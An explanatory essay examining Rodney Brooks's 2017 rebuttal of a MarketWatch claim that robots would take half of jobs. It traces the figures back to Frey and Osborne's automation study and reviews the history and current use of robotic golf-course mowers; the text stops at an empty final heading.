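# Rodney Brooks on the claim that robots will take half of all jobs

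## What did Brooks write, and what was he objecting to?

In September 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published an essay on why people so often get the future of robots and artificial intelligence (AI) wrong. He opened with a claim, from a story on the financial news site MarketWatch, that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. "The claims are ludicrous," he wrote. The story included a chart whose numbers originated in a widely cited 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Brooks attacked the chart without naming the study.

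Brooks had built and sold robots for much of his career. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and ran its AI laboratory, and then its larger successor, from 1997 to 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and founded Rethink Robotics, whose robots Baxter and Sawyer worked in factories. His biography page, MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, lists a seat on a technology advisory council of John Deere, which makes lawn mowers.

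Brooks had already discussed robots and jobs in a July 2016 interview with General Electric, *Why Robots Aren't a Real Threat to Jobs* (Brooks, 2016). He compared a factory robot to an electric drill: a contractor with a drill needs fewer people for the same amount of remodelling, and nobody thinks drills are horrible for that reason. The comparison seems to concede more than he intended, since needing fewer people is one way jobs are lost. Brooks was selling robots at the time, which gave him a reason to tell workers their jobs were safe. It also gave him a reason to make robots sound capable, but his 2017 essay made them sound less so.

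### Two versions of the essay

Brooks published the longer version of his essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, on his own website on 7 September 2017. MIT Technology Review ran a shorter version on 6 October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, and the blogger Morris reposted the opening of that version under the same title. Both versions begin with a complaint about "hysteria" over how powerful AI and robots will become, how quickly, and what they will do to jobs. They differ slightly after that, in ways that affect which claims Brooks can be held to.

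In the post, Brooks (2017) says he is writing on 2 September and picks out two news items from the previous 48 hours. One is a *New York Times* opinion piece by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Brooks liked the piece, in which Etzioni argued against the idea that AI threatens human existence and proposed rules for how people use AI, while others wanted to regulate the research itself. The other item is the MarketWatch story. So from the start Brooks treats the fear of losing work and the fear of extinction as two cases of one hysteria. The magazine version doesn't mention Etzioni, and in it Brooks says he "recently saw" the MarketWatch story.

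The numbers also differ. In the post, Brooks objects to forecasts of "massive disruptions of 90%, and even as much as 97%" in jobs that require someone to be physically on site. In the magazine, he objects to "the end of more than 90 percent" of such jobs. An occupation can be massively disrupted without ending, so the magazine wording attributes a stronger claim to the chart.

The magazine version also commits Brooks to a stronger claim of his own. In the post he writes only that mistaken predictions make people fear things that are not going to happen. In the magazine he lists those things, starting with "the wide-scale destruction of jobs", and gives no date. Read literally, this means robots will never destroy jobs on a wide scale. Someone could accept everything Brooks wrote in the post about a 10-to-20-year forecast and still think they will do so by, say, 2070.

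### The MarketWatch story

Sue Chang wrote the story for MarketWatch. Clayton DeKorne, who edits magazines for the building trade, summarised it (DeKorne, in *How Long Before You Lose Your Job to a Computer?*). By his account, Chang presented a chart based on University of Oxford data and reported that robots would take over half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. She quoted Jeff Desjardins, an editor at the infographics site Visual Capitalist, who thought service jobs that rely on drivers were probably next, because computers were getting better at perception.

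Chang added the caveats that machines were unlikely to replace people en masse, and that nurses, teachers and police officers had little to fear because their work takes "compassion, understanding and moral judgment". The first caveat is hard to reconcile with the headline number, since robots taking half of all jobs within 20 years would ordinarily count as replacement en masse. Brooks mentions none of the caveats.

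DeKorne's own article suggests that Brooks was attacking a view someone actually held. DeKorne asked how long his readers had before a computer took their job, and answered that in most industries, including construction, it was "Not long." He listed carpenters and construction labourers among the disappearing jobs, and wrote in his caption to the chart that the black area showed jobs that "will disappear". He then exempted remodelers and anyone who has to negotiate with a building inspector. He read the chart much as Brooks did, as a picture of which jobs would be gone, but unlike Brooks he believed it.

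DeKorne credited the chart to Visual Capitalist, but that site's page, *Visualizing the Jobs Lost to Automation*, credits Henrik Lindberg. The page also says that the chart gives an "expected value" for each job title, meaning an average weighted by probability. Brooks described the MarketWatch story as that day's news, but the chart was older. The forum user O(1) (2017) made a copy of the Visual Capitalist page that is dated 30 May.

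### The passage, claim by claim

Brooks calls the claim that robots will take half of today's jobs ludicrous, but he never argues against it directly. He gives no figure of his own for how many jobs robots might take, and he doesn't say in the passage when he would expect robots to do the work in question. Counted from the story, 10 to 20 years means between 2027 and 2037.

As an example, Brooks writes that the story "appears to say" that the United States will go from one million "grounds and maintenance workers" to only 50,000, a fall of 95 percent, because robots will take over their jobs. The hedge is in both versions and is sensible, given that remark about expected values. But Brooks doesn't ask what else the chart could mean, and in the next sentence he argues against the apparent forecast.

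US statisticians call these people grounds maintenance workers. The "and" in "grounds and maintenance workers" wrongly suggests that the group includes people who repair buildings. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes them as workers who install and maintain landscapes, prune trees and shrubs, and keep vegetation "attractive, orderly, and safe". Their median pay in 2024 was $38,470. An archived government profile, *Grounds Maintenance Workers*, put the group at about 1.2 million jobs in 2010. Landscaping and groundskeeping workers held 1,151,500 of those jobs, and tree trimmers and pruners held 50,600.

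Mowing is only part of a groundskeeper's work. The career site My Next Move's *Landscaping & Groundskeeping Workers* also lists laying sod, planting, digging, raking, installing sprinklers, picking up litter and building small block walls. The same worker may use a chainsaw, a hedge trimmer and a snow blower. A machine that replaced 95 percent of these people would have to do most of that, outdoors, on other people's property. Brooks doesn't say this explicitly, but it is the best reason to think he chose his example well.

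Then he asks how many robots are "currently operational in those jobs", and how many "realistic demonstrations" there have been of robots working in this area. He answers zero to both, in capitals. He cites no source for either answer, so readers have to rely on his authority, which is considerable in robotics. The answers also depend heavily on the qualifying words. A robot mower in a private garden, which a reader soon brought up in the comments, might count as neither operational in those jobs nor a realistic demonstration of them.

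Even if both zeros are right, they describe 2017, and the forecast is about 2027 to 2037. To use them against the forecast, Brooks also needs a premise about how long robots take to go from a first demonstration to ordinary paid work. He supplies one at the end of the essay, in the last of the seven errors he describes.

Finally, he writes that "similar stories apply" to the other jobs in the chart that require physical presence and face cuts of 90 percent or more. This is the weakest step in his argument. Visual Capitalist named retail salespersons, cashiers, fast food counter workers and truck drivers as people likely to have fewer opportunities. Cashiers have to be on site, but a shop can replace them with self-service tills or online sales, without using robots. Counting robots is therefore a poor test for checkout jobs, though it is a fair one for hedge trimming. The passage doesn't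 cover office work. One reader who liked the post agreed that groundskeepers had nothing to worry about, but said that radiologists, dermatologists and lawyers who read documents for a living certainly did.

### Seven errors, and four kinds of prediction

The essay's title refers to seven errors. The first is overestimating a technology in the short run while underestimating it in the long run. The second is treating an imagined technology as magic, with no limits. The third is assuming that a machine that performs one task well has the wider competence of a person who can do it. The fourth is being misled by "suitcase words" such as "learn", which carry many meanings. The fifth is believing that progress must be exponential. The sixth is imagining, as Hollywood does, one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world. The seventh is expecting new machines to come into wide use much faster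 than they do.

In the post Brooks first sorts the predictions he has in mind into four kinds, lettered A to D:

- A is artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world.
- B is the Singularity, the idea that AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself beyond anything we can foresee.
- C is misaligned values, where very capable machines pursue goals that clash with ours.
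- D is malevolent AI that sets out to destroy humanity.

He then marks each error with the letters of the predictions it undermines most. He marks the error about exponentials "A,B,B,B,…", and the repeated B suggests that he thinks it especially undermines predictions of the Singularity.

The essay opens with a jobs forecast but sorts its errors under four lettered headings, none of them for job loss, so readers have to work out for themselves which errors Chang's story commits. The most obvious candidate is the error about the speed of deployment, and the next most obvious is overestimating in the short run. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) used the half-of-all-jobs claim to illustrate the second.

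The Hollywood error may also apply. The chart blacks out a large part of the jobs of 2016 and adds no new ones, so it shows today's world with a single change, although Visual Capitalist did point out in the text beside it that machines often create jobs too. Mistaking performance for competence would fit anyone who watched a robot cut a flat lawn and concluded that it could do a groundskeeper's job, but nothing in DeKorne's summary suggests that Chang reasoned that way. The errors associated with the Singularity, magic and exponentials, have little to do with the story. No item on the list covers misreading a statistic, which may have happened when a chart of expected values became a news story about jobs that will disappear.

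### How people received it

Boing Boing reprinted the jobs passage from the magazine on 9 October 2017, three days after it came out, and called the list "indispensable reading for AI skeptics and believers alike". It didn't question either side's numbers. Others didn't discuss the jobs claim. The blog kottke.org, in its *posts about Rodney Brooks*, quoted a section in which Isaac Newton is handed an iPhone. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists the essay in its references, among articles on whether AI will kill us all. H2O's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Reading Group*, a set of course readings, assigned it with the question of whether Brooks is ever "too harsh".

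The best objection on jobs came from a reader of the original post. He granted that the technology to replace people at complex physical tasks did not exist yet, and that the MarketWatch figures might be inaccurate. But he argued that machine learning had overtaken decades of older AI work in about five years, and that the improvements would probably be enough to replace much of the human labour in retail, checkout and cleaning. He therefore thought Brooks should not dismiss the figures so quickly. Brooks replied that there was no evidence at all that superintelligent machines were possible. That may be a good answer to someone who fears superintelligence, but it does not address the reader's argument about retail and cleaning jobs.

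Another reader, a software specialist who had retrained as an audiologist at 50, had built an image classifier in his spare time. He expected a wave of AI products within three to five years and "massive loss/displacement of jobs". Brooks told him that the next post would give specific dates, so that they could look back and "see who was righter".

Brooks has published a scorecard of his dated predictions every year since 2018 and plans to continue until 2050. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who follows the scorecards on his blog, quotes Brooks as explaining that he meant the dates to temper expectations such as "all manual labor of humans about to disappear". By January 2025 Brooks had stated his view of employment more plainly than in either version of the essay, saying that the tasks within white-collar and blue-collar work may shift, "but the jobs are not going away."

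## Where did the two figures come from?

Both numbers that Brooks attacked go back to one working paper, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey and Osborne asked how susceptible American jobs were to computerisation, by which they meant automation "by means of computer-controlled equipment". That covers robots, but also self-service tills and programs that read legal documents. The journal version came out in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in January 2017, a few months before Visual Capitalist ran the chart.

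### Seventy labels and nine variables

Frey and Osborne adapted their method from economists who had tried to identify which jobs could move abroad. One of them, Alan Blinder, read job descriptions and scored each occupation by his own judgement, which is hard for others to replicate. Others ranked occupations mechanically from survey data, and some of those rankings put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move and data entry keyers among the hardest. Frey and Osborne combined the two approaches by judging a few occupations by hand and having a computer extend those judgements to the rest.

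Their data came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation's tasks and required skills. After they merged some entries and dropped those with missing data, they had 702 occupations covering 138.4 million jobs, about 97 percent of US employment in 2010.

Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each one 1 if it was automatable and 0 if it was not. They asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, though they allowed for employers simplifying the tasks first. They picked the occupations they felt surest about. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, dishwashers and accountants, and 33 got a 0, including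 nurses, lawyers and plumbers. Some of these labels were strong claims. Taken literally, the label for accountants means that the equipment of 2013, given enough data, could have done everything an accountant or auditor does.

Next they chose nine O*NET variables to stand for the things they thought machines would go on finding difficult:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions.
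- Creativity: originality and knowledge of fine arts.
- Social skill: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Most of these are ratings of how much skill a job needs. The scale for manual dexterity, for example, runs from screwing in a light bulb, to packing oranges into crates quickly, to performing open-heart surgery.

Then they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It gives each occupation a hidden automatability value, f, and converts this into a probability of computerisation with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f of about 2.9 gives 0.95. They estimated f for the 632 unlabelled occupations by assuming that occupations with similar values on the nine variables are about equally automatable. If an occupation is unlike any of the labelled ones,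 its estimated probability moves towards 0.5.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and checked its answers against the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Its average AUC was 0.894. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. A simpler linear model got 0.827.

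An AUC near 0.9 is good, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, not with real automation. If they had mislabelled both accountants and credit analysts, the classifier would have scored higher by repeating the mistake. Frey and Osborne recognised this and used a separate symbol for whether an occupation is truly computerisable, noting that nobody can judge this until someone has computerised it.

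The classifier's scores could also override the labels. The researchers had labelled waiters and waitresses 0, but the classifier scored them 0.94. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, defended this result, writing that the algorithm "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. This is weak evidence, because one chain shows that some customers will eat without a waiter, not that machines can do everything waiters do. The test above also counted agreement with the labels in the classifier's favour, which makes it awkward to count a disagreement in its favour too.

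### What the 47 percent counts

Frey and Osborne classed occupations scoring above 0.7 as high risk. These accounted for 47 percent of US employment, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 percent of employment was at medium risk, and 33 percent was at low risk, with scores below 0.3.

The 47 percent is the share of people who worked in occupations above a cut-off. Each occupation counts in full or not at all, so the total includes every carpenter, at 0.72, and no janitors, at 0.66.

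Frey and Osborne are explicit about the limits of this number. They say the high-risk occupations could be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they write, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out future wages and the price of machinery, although employers have little reason to buy a machine when labour is cheaper. They also left out regulation and public resistance, giving the example of a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records that the UK government scrapped after doctors resisted it. They didn't count new jobs, or cases where a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks and frees up time for other tasks.

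Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they say that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". They also suggest reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline", on which computers are likely to replace the high-scoring occupations "relatively soon". A reasonably careful reader could take this as a forecast for the next 10 to 20 years.

### The grounds scores

Frey and Osborne's appendix gives landscaping and groundskeeping workers a score of 0.95. Workers who spray pesticides on vegetation get 0.97, tree trimmers and pruners 0.77, and the supervisors of landscaping crews 0.57. The researchers did not hand-label any of these four occupations, so all four scores are extrapolated from other kinds of work.

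The researchers, however, gave the most similar jobs a 0, meaning they thought machines couldn't fully do them. US statisticians put grounds maintenance in the same broad group as building cleaning, and the only hand-labeled occupation in that group was maids and housekeeping cleaners. The researchers labeled it 0, and the classifier scored it 0.69. They also gave a 0 to hunters and trappers, who work outdoors on rough land, and the classifier scored them 0.77. Along with waiters, that makes three physical jobs that the researchers labeled 0 and the classifier rated as probably automatable.

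Frey and Osborne's averages for each risk group suggest why. High-risk jobs needed more manual dexterity than low-risk jobs (36 against 22) and involved more work in cramped spaces (31 against 19), although both features were supposed to protect a job. They also needed much less originality (32 against 51) and persuasion (32 against 48). So the scores seem to depend mostly on how little inventing and persuading a job involves. Groundskeepers do little of either, which may account for most of their score of 0.95.

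None of the nine variables measures slopes, mud, weather or the difficulty of telling a weed from a seedling. Frey and Osborne treat the variable for cramped spaces as a measure of unstructured work, but a park can be highly irregular without being cramped. They did understand the general problem, and wrote that robots cope better in warehouses and supermarkets than in cluttered homes, and that construction sites are difficult because their layout and the weather vary. Builders can get around this by making parts of a building in a factory, but groundskeepers have to do their work on site.

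Frey and Osborne also wrote that the main problems of robot perception and manipulation were "unlikely to be fully resolved in the next decade or two". This is close to Brooks's view, and it is hard to reconcile with their probability of 0.95 for groundskeeping unless the job needs only simple perception and manipulation. But they had some reasons for optimism, and listed lawn mowing among the household chores that robots were already doing. Their example of a cheap, general-purpose robot was Brooks's Baxter, at $22,000, and they expected robot sales to grow faster as employers adopted machines like it.

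### From 0.95 to 50,000

Lindberg shares his graphics and code on the website GitHub as halhen, in *viz-pub*, under a licence that lets anyone republish them with credit. That helps explain how an individual's chart could end up on a financial news site. Desjardins, who wrote the Visual Capitalist post, explained that the chart applies Frey and Osborne's probabilities to US jobs as of 2016. For about a million groundskeepers the sum is:

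1,000,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 50,000

This reproduces the figure Brooks quoted, so Lindberg almost certainly used the landscaping score. He may have applied it to landscaping workers alone or combined scores across all grounds maintenance workers, but the choice makes little difference. Combining the scores using the 2010 job counts for landscapers and tree trimmers would leave about 58,000 jobs out of every million, which someone reading a chart by eye could easily take for 50,000.

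The multiplication is correct, but the result is easy to misunderstand. A probability of computerisation is the chance that machines can do all of an occupation's tasks. On the study's numbers, there is a 95 percent chance that all million jobs are automatable and a 5 percent chance that the occupation as a whole is not. If every automatable job disappeared, either no jobs or a million would be left. The 50,000 figure is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by probability. Similarly, a coin toss for $100 has an expected value of $50 but pays either $100 or nothing. The standard deviation of the number of jobs left, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is about 218,000, more than four times the average.

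The same "if" applies to the chart. Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do a job, and a job can survive long after that becomes possible. So even as an average, 50,000 is not an estimate of how many groundskeepers will be left.

Expected values are more useful when added up over hundreds of occupations, because some of the errors cancel out. But the errors cancel much less when the same invention affects many occupations. For example, a breakthrough in robot hands would threaten groundskeepers, roofers and warehouse packers at once.

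Desjardins added to the confusion by using "expected" in two senses. He wrote that the chart shows jobs "expected to disappear as a result of automation", where the word means "likely". In his remark about expected values, which comes just after, it means "averaged".

The chart's total also measures something different from the 47 percent, though both come from the same scores. Suppose an economy has three occupations with 100 workers each, and their scores are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1. Only the first score is above 0.7, so 33 percent of workers are in the high-risk category. The expected loss, calculated the chart's way, is 95 + 60 + 10 = 165 workers out of 300, or 55 percent. If the scores are instead 0.75, 0.75 and 0, the high-risk share is larger than the expected loss, at 67 percent compared with 50 percent.

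Frey and Osborne's risk groups limit the expected loss to between about 39 percent of 2010 jobs, if every occupation had the lowest score its group allows, and about 70 percent, if every occupation had the highest. "Half of all jobs" could be 47 percent rounded up, or it could come from the black area of the chart. DeKorne's summary of the MarketWatch story has "over half", which fits the chart better but could also be loose rounding.

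### From "automatable" to "lost"

The claim changed in three ways between the study and the headline. Jobs that machines might be able to do became jobs that would disappear, a change Desjardins had already made in describing the chart. "Some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" became 10 to 20 years. Computer-controlled equipment became robots, although the high-risk category is full of loan officers, bookkeepers and office clerks, and software is much more likely than robots to take over their work.

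Frey and Osborne contributed to the switch to robots. In 2015 they worked with the BBC on a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which let people look up their own occupation, according to an account published by REF, the UK's national assessment of university research.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank that wanted more automation, criticized the study but, like MarketWatch, read it as a forecast of losses. Its *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs*, published in August 2017, a month before Brooks's post, traced "virtually all this automation alarmism" to Frey and Osborne and described their paper as a warning that technology "will destroy 47 percent of U.S. jobs". Another post from Visual Capitalist made a different mistake. It reported that the remaining 53 percent of jobs were unlikely to be affected at all, but more than a third of those were in the medium-risk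 group.

Osborne and Frey replied to such readings in April 2018. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote. They said they had estimated how exposed existing jobs were to new technology, had given no timeline, and had neither intended nor suggested an "employment apocalypse". They drew a comparison with farming, which employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. Someone asking in 1900 which jobs machines could take over might have reached a number like 47 percent, but that would not have meant mass unemployment by 1920.

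Frey and Osborne are right about the apocalypse, but their reply goes too far in adding that the study "said nothing about the pace" of automation. The 2013 paper includes a rough timeline and the phrase "perhaps a decade or two", and "truck driving will soon be automated" is hard to read as anything but a prediction. Their own institution, the Oxford Martin School, called the 47 percent figure "a startling prediction about the future of work" in *Robot-proof* (2019).

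Frey also remained worried that automation would replace workers. When he published a book on the history of automation in 2019, Axios' *Future* (2019) reported his view that many technologies then in development looked likely to do so. The examples were shops without cashiers, Google's AI assistant and self-driving vehicles, each with millions of American jobs at stake.

Brooks's ridicule of the headline is justified. The headline turned an estimate of what machines might be able to do into a forecast of what robots would do by a set date, and nothing in the study supports a fall to 50,000 groundskeepers. The study is harder to fault, because its authors had said four years before Brooks wrote that they were not estimating job losses. But they did publish the 0.95 figure, which means that machines will very probably be able to do every task in landscaping and groundskeeping, and they reached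 it without labelling the occupation or measuring the ground where the work is done. Brooks had good reason to find that implausible, regardless of when employers might act on it.

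## Was it true that no robots did this work, and did that refute the forecast?

Readers objected to Brooks's two zeros in the comments under his post. One pointed out that robot lawn mowers had been on sale to consumers for a while and linked to Husqvarna's. Another argued that the mowers could reduce jobs, because a homeowner who buys one stops paying a lawn service, and a lawn service that buys one for $1,000 can bring one fewer worker.

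Brooks answered that he had owned a robot mower around 2000 or 2001. So he knew about these machines when he wrote "ZERO", and he left them out because he thought home and commercial mowing had "completely different requirements".

He gave an example from iRobot, which in the 1990s developed a robot for cleaning shops. It combined sweeping, wet cleaning and polishing, which had each needed a separate hand-pushed machine. Customers never adopted the automatic version, but iRobot licensed the three-in-one design as a manual machine that needed a third of the labour, and that version reached the market. The Roomba, launched in 2002 mainly for carpets at home, was a different machine.

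The example supports Brooks by showing that home and commercial robots can have little in common, and that buyers may turn down a robot even after someone has built it. But two-thirds of the labour in the task disappeared without any robot.

Brooks was also right that the home mowers of the time couldn't do commercial work. Zeitzew (2007), in *Autonomous Utility Mower*, named seven makers of consumer robot mowers and judged that none of their machines came close to meeting the needs of sports turf. But Zeitzew was describing a different kind of machine, meant for jobs such as mowing a public golf course.

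### Golf courses before September 2017

Brooks's zeros are doubtful for golf courses. US statisticians count greenskeepers, who maintain golf courses, as grounds maintenance workers, according to *Grounds Maintenance Workers*. A robot that mows a golf course is therefore doing part of "those jobs".

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a robot mower in August 2000. They ran it more than 50 times, and each time it mowed six ten-metre rows. By December it was making runs of over a kilometre, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Automated Turf Management*. The researchers wanted it to detect obstacles as small as a golf ball and to steer with centimetre precision. In *Autonomous Coverage Operations in Semi-Structured Outdoor Environments*, Batavia, Roth and Singh (2002) reported over 90 kilometres of autonomous driving by a Carnegie Mellon robot, on generally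 obstacle-free terrain that they had mapped beforehand. The university also built a prototype mower with the manufacturer Toro for golf courses, sports fields and commercial landscapes (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Golf Course Mowing*).

Student robots did worse in a yearly mowing contest that the Institute of Navigation, a professional society, started with three university teams (Geospatial World, *GPS used in lawn mower competition*). In 2010 only one robot cut more than half of its grass (American City & County, *Cleveland-based mowing robot is a cut above the rest*, 2010). The next year's winner in the basic division cut 76 percent and the runner-up 51 percent (The Alligator, *UF robotic lawn mower takes top prize at competition*, 2011). In 2012 the advanced robots had to mow along a picket fence and around a flowerbed while avoiding a radio-controlled poodle, and only one team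 did it on the first attempt (Wright State University, *Engineering students mow their way to victory*, 2012). These contests show how hard it is for a robot to mow a garden, but student teams are a poor guide to what companies could build.

By then a company was already selling a robot for mowing putting greens. Precise Path Robotics tested its RG3 in 2009 on the Cypress course at Bonita Bay in Naples, Florida, where it mowed more than three million square feet of greens. In early 2010 the course began using it regularly, starting at 6 a.m. in the dark alongside the ordinary mowers. These details came from the company and were reported in SportsField Management's *Robotic mower makes history* (2010). Gilhully (2016), an agronomist at the United States Golf Association (USGA), which doesn't sell mowers, wrote in *Four For The Price Of One* that adoption had been slow but the results "outstanding".

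The most awkward case for Brooks dates from 7 August 2017, less than a month before he wrote his post. USGA's *Maximizing Productivity With Robotic Mowers* (2017) reports that the Santaluz Club in San Diego had bought five robotic greens mowers, which cut the number of employees needed to prepare the course each morning from eleven to seven. The other four moved to extra tasks, such as edging the turf around sprinklers and picking weedy grass out of the greens by hand.

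Both of Brooks's zeros were wrong. Robots were operating in those jobs, and researchers had given realistic demonstrations 17 years earlier. "Almost none" would have been right. According to GolfPass' *Tech Talk*, the RG3's seller said a dozen or more American and Canadian courses had used it. The amusement, gambling and recreation industry, which includes golf, employs only about 8 percent of grounds maintenance workers, and these robots did one task on the smoothest part of the course.

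They were also easy to overlook. Fifteen years after Bonita Bay, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the Philadelphia Cricket Club the first course in the nation to make autonomous mowers part of its workflow.

### What the machines do in 2025 and 2026

The RG3 had only moderate success, and its later owner, Cub Cadet, stopped making it in 2020. More than a dozen other brands have appeared since, according to TurfNet's *Robots help redirect labor while also bringing increased expectations*, and makers have turned from greens to larger areas, where robots can save more labour. The Philadelphia Cricket Club runs about 30 Husqvarna robots on its lawns, tennis courts, an athletic field and parts of its three golf courses. Barton Hills, a club in Michigan, also has 30, and used robots while hosting the US Senior Women's Open in August 2026, according to Golfdom's *2026 U.S. Senior Women's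 Open showcases robotic mowing* (2026). Atlanta Athletic Club uses robots to mow everything except the greens on its par-3 course, and extended them to the rough of a second course in late 2025, the USGA reported. Husqvarna has about 150 client clubs in the UK and Ireland, according to Golf Monthly's *How Robot Mowers Are Transforming Golf Courses*.

Greenkeepers rated the quality of robotic mowing very highly in a research project on golf courses in five Nordic countries from 2020 to 2023. In trials on separate plots, robots usually matched or beat conventional mowers, though they did worse on some grasses in the rough late in the season. Husqvarna part-funded the project, but the researchers published the unfavourable results too. According to the USGA, clubs with many robots may need an employee to program and maintain them.

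Most grounds workers are employed outside golf courses, where robots have made less progress than on the courses themselves. Toro sells an autonomous mower to landscape contractors, and its *ProLine Autonomous Mowing Intelligence* recommends the machine for large open properties. Kubista (2025), who works for the manufacturer RC Mowers, wrote that autonomous mowing was in a "critical early-adoption phase", comparable to robot vacuums in the early 2010s, with towns, airports and schools experimenting. Manufacturers have an incentive to exaggerate adoption, so this account probably doesn't understate it.

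Besides mowing, planting, digging and raking, grounds maintenance workers edge and fertilise lawns, weed beds, fell damaged trees and spray pesticides. Some repair playgrounds and buildings, paint team logos on sports fields or dig graves. The August 2026 edition of *Grounds Maintenance Workers* describes people doing this work with shears, shovels, chainsaws and backhoes, and doesn't mention robots.

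Spraying may be next. Golfdom's *Industry News* (2026) reported that the company Frost released an autonomous sprayer in February 2026, at first only to its existing customers. The closest equivalents for planting and weeding are on farms. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) listed robotic farm implements for planting, weeding and harvesting low crops among the capabilities that were "coming along". However, straight rows of lettuces in a field are much easier to weed than a mixed flowerbed.

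Even where robots mow a lot of grass, they save fairly little labour. The Four Seasons resort in Orlando uses a dozen robots to mow 18.5 acres, and its equipment manager says they save about 20 hours a week (GCM's *Autonomous tech has its moment at CTS facility tour* (2026)). That is about half a full-time job, or less than two hours a week per robot.

The reader who expected lawn services to need fewer people was right that robots save hours of labor. Whether anyone loses a job depends on how the employer uses those hours, and golf clubs mostly use them to improve the turf. The Cricket Club's Dan Meersman told TurfNet that "there will be a raising of standards", and another superintendent said members expect better conditions when the staff get new machines. A contractor bidding to mow an office park has less reason to improve the turf, because the client may prefer a lower price to a neater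 lawn. Robots may therefore be worse for workers elsewhere than at golf clubs.

### From "none now" to "not within 20 years"

To extend his argument from 2017 to 2037, Brooks relies on the seventh error he lists, which concerns the speed of deployment. He starts with cost. A web company can release new features almost hourly, because an extra copy of a program costs next to nothing and it can quickly withdraw a bad release. Every extra machine costs money, and owners keep old machines that still work. Brooks expected many cars sold in 2017 to still be on the road in 2040. The US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built no later than 1963. Factories ran software from 1990 and controlled their production lines with a type of device introduced in 1968, and one large maker of these devices aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

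His best example is the self-driving car. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later self-driving cars had still not been deployed, and Brooks thought deployment could take "four or five or six decades" from 1987, which would be 2027 to 2047.

The argument from old equipment is weaker for mowers than for bombers. Santaluz expected its robots to pay for themselves within three years, and an owner who believes that has a reason to replace a mower that still works. But the finances vary from club to club. The RG3 cost $45,000, according to Rizzi's *"Reggie" the Robotic Mower Cuts Greens, Costs at Perry Park*. Perry Park, in Colorado, later leased its machines for $36,000 a year (GCM's *Worth mowing about*), about what one grounds worker earns. A superintendent writing in Golf Course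 Industry's *Do robotic mowers dream of electric turf?* turned the RG3 down because his course opened for only six months a year and its crew was already too small to reduce.

The history of robot mowing disproves Brooks's counts of zero, but it fits very well with the seventh error he describes, which is overestimating how quickly new technology is deployed. Carnegie Mellon demonstrated its mower in 2000, Bonita Bay put a robot to work in 2010, and in 2025 a manufacturer still described the industry as in early adoption.

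The first demonstration of robotic golf-course mowing will be 37 years old by 2037, which is long enough for wide deployment even by Brooks's standards. His argument is much stronger for the rest of the job, such as pruning, planting and repairs.

Brooks has since estimated how long robot technology takes to mature. *Deployment at scale takes decades*, from April 2025, describes a method he helped invent in 1985 that lets a robot map its surroundings while tracking its own position. The method took 30 years to start becoming practical. In the September 2025 talk, he proposed that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 percent of the time, and another ten for each additional 9. By this rule, a hedge-pruning robot first demonstrated in 2027 would still fail one time in a thousand in 2037, and employers would only then be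 starting to buy it in large numbers.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks added that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, that hardware takes longer, and that a technology needs over 50 years of deployment at scale to reshape an economy. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and attributed it to a wish to live in a special time. That is a guess about the reader's motives and doesn't settle the question. His only example for the 20-year figure is the spread of the Unix and Linux operating systems.

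Self-driving cars, another of his examples, suggest that hardware is sometimes deployed faster. In 2017 he could say that nobody had deployed them. Nine years later he rode home, or nearly home, in a San Francisco taxi run by Waymo, which by his account has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in the city. Brooks stresses that this is tiny next to the number of cars there, and he points out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck. That matters for his own predictions, which were about cars that drive themselves without such help, but a taxi driver loses the fare whether or not the car needs it. The absence of self-driving cars in 2017 was therefore a poor guide to whether any would be in use within ten years, though it was a better guide to whether there would be many.

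The other example is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reported that it had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, and admitted that he had not foreseen this. But SpaceX both builds and flies the Falcon 9, and was its own customer for about half the launches. Grounds maintenance is spread over a great many employers, and a fifth of the workers are self-employed, so each employer and self-employed worker would have to decide separately to buy a robot.

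### Evidence, and a page of code

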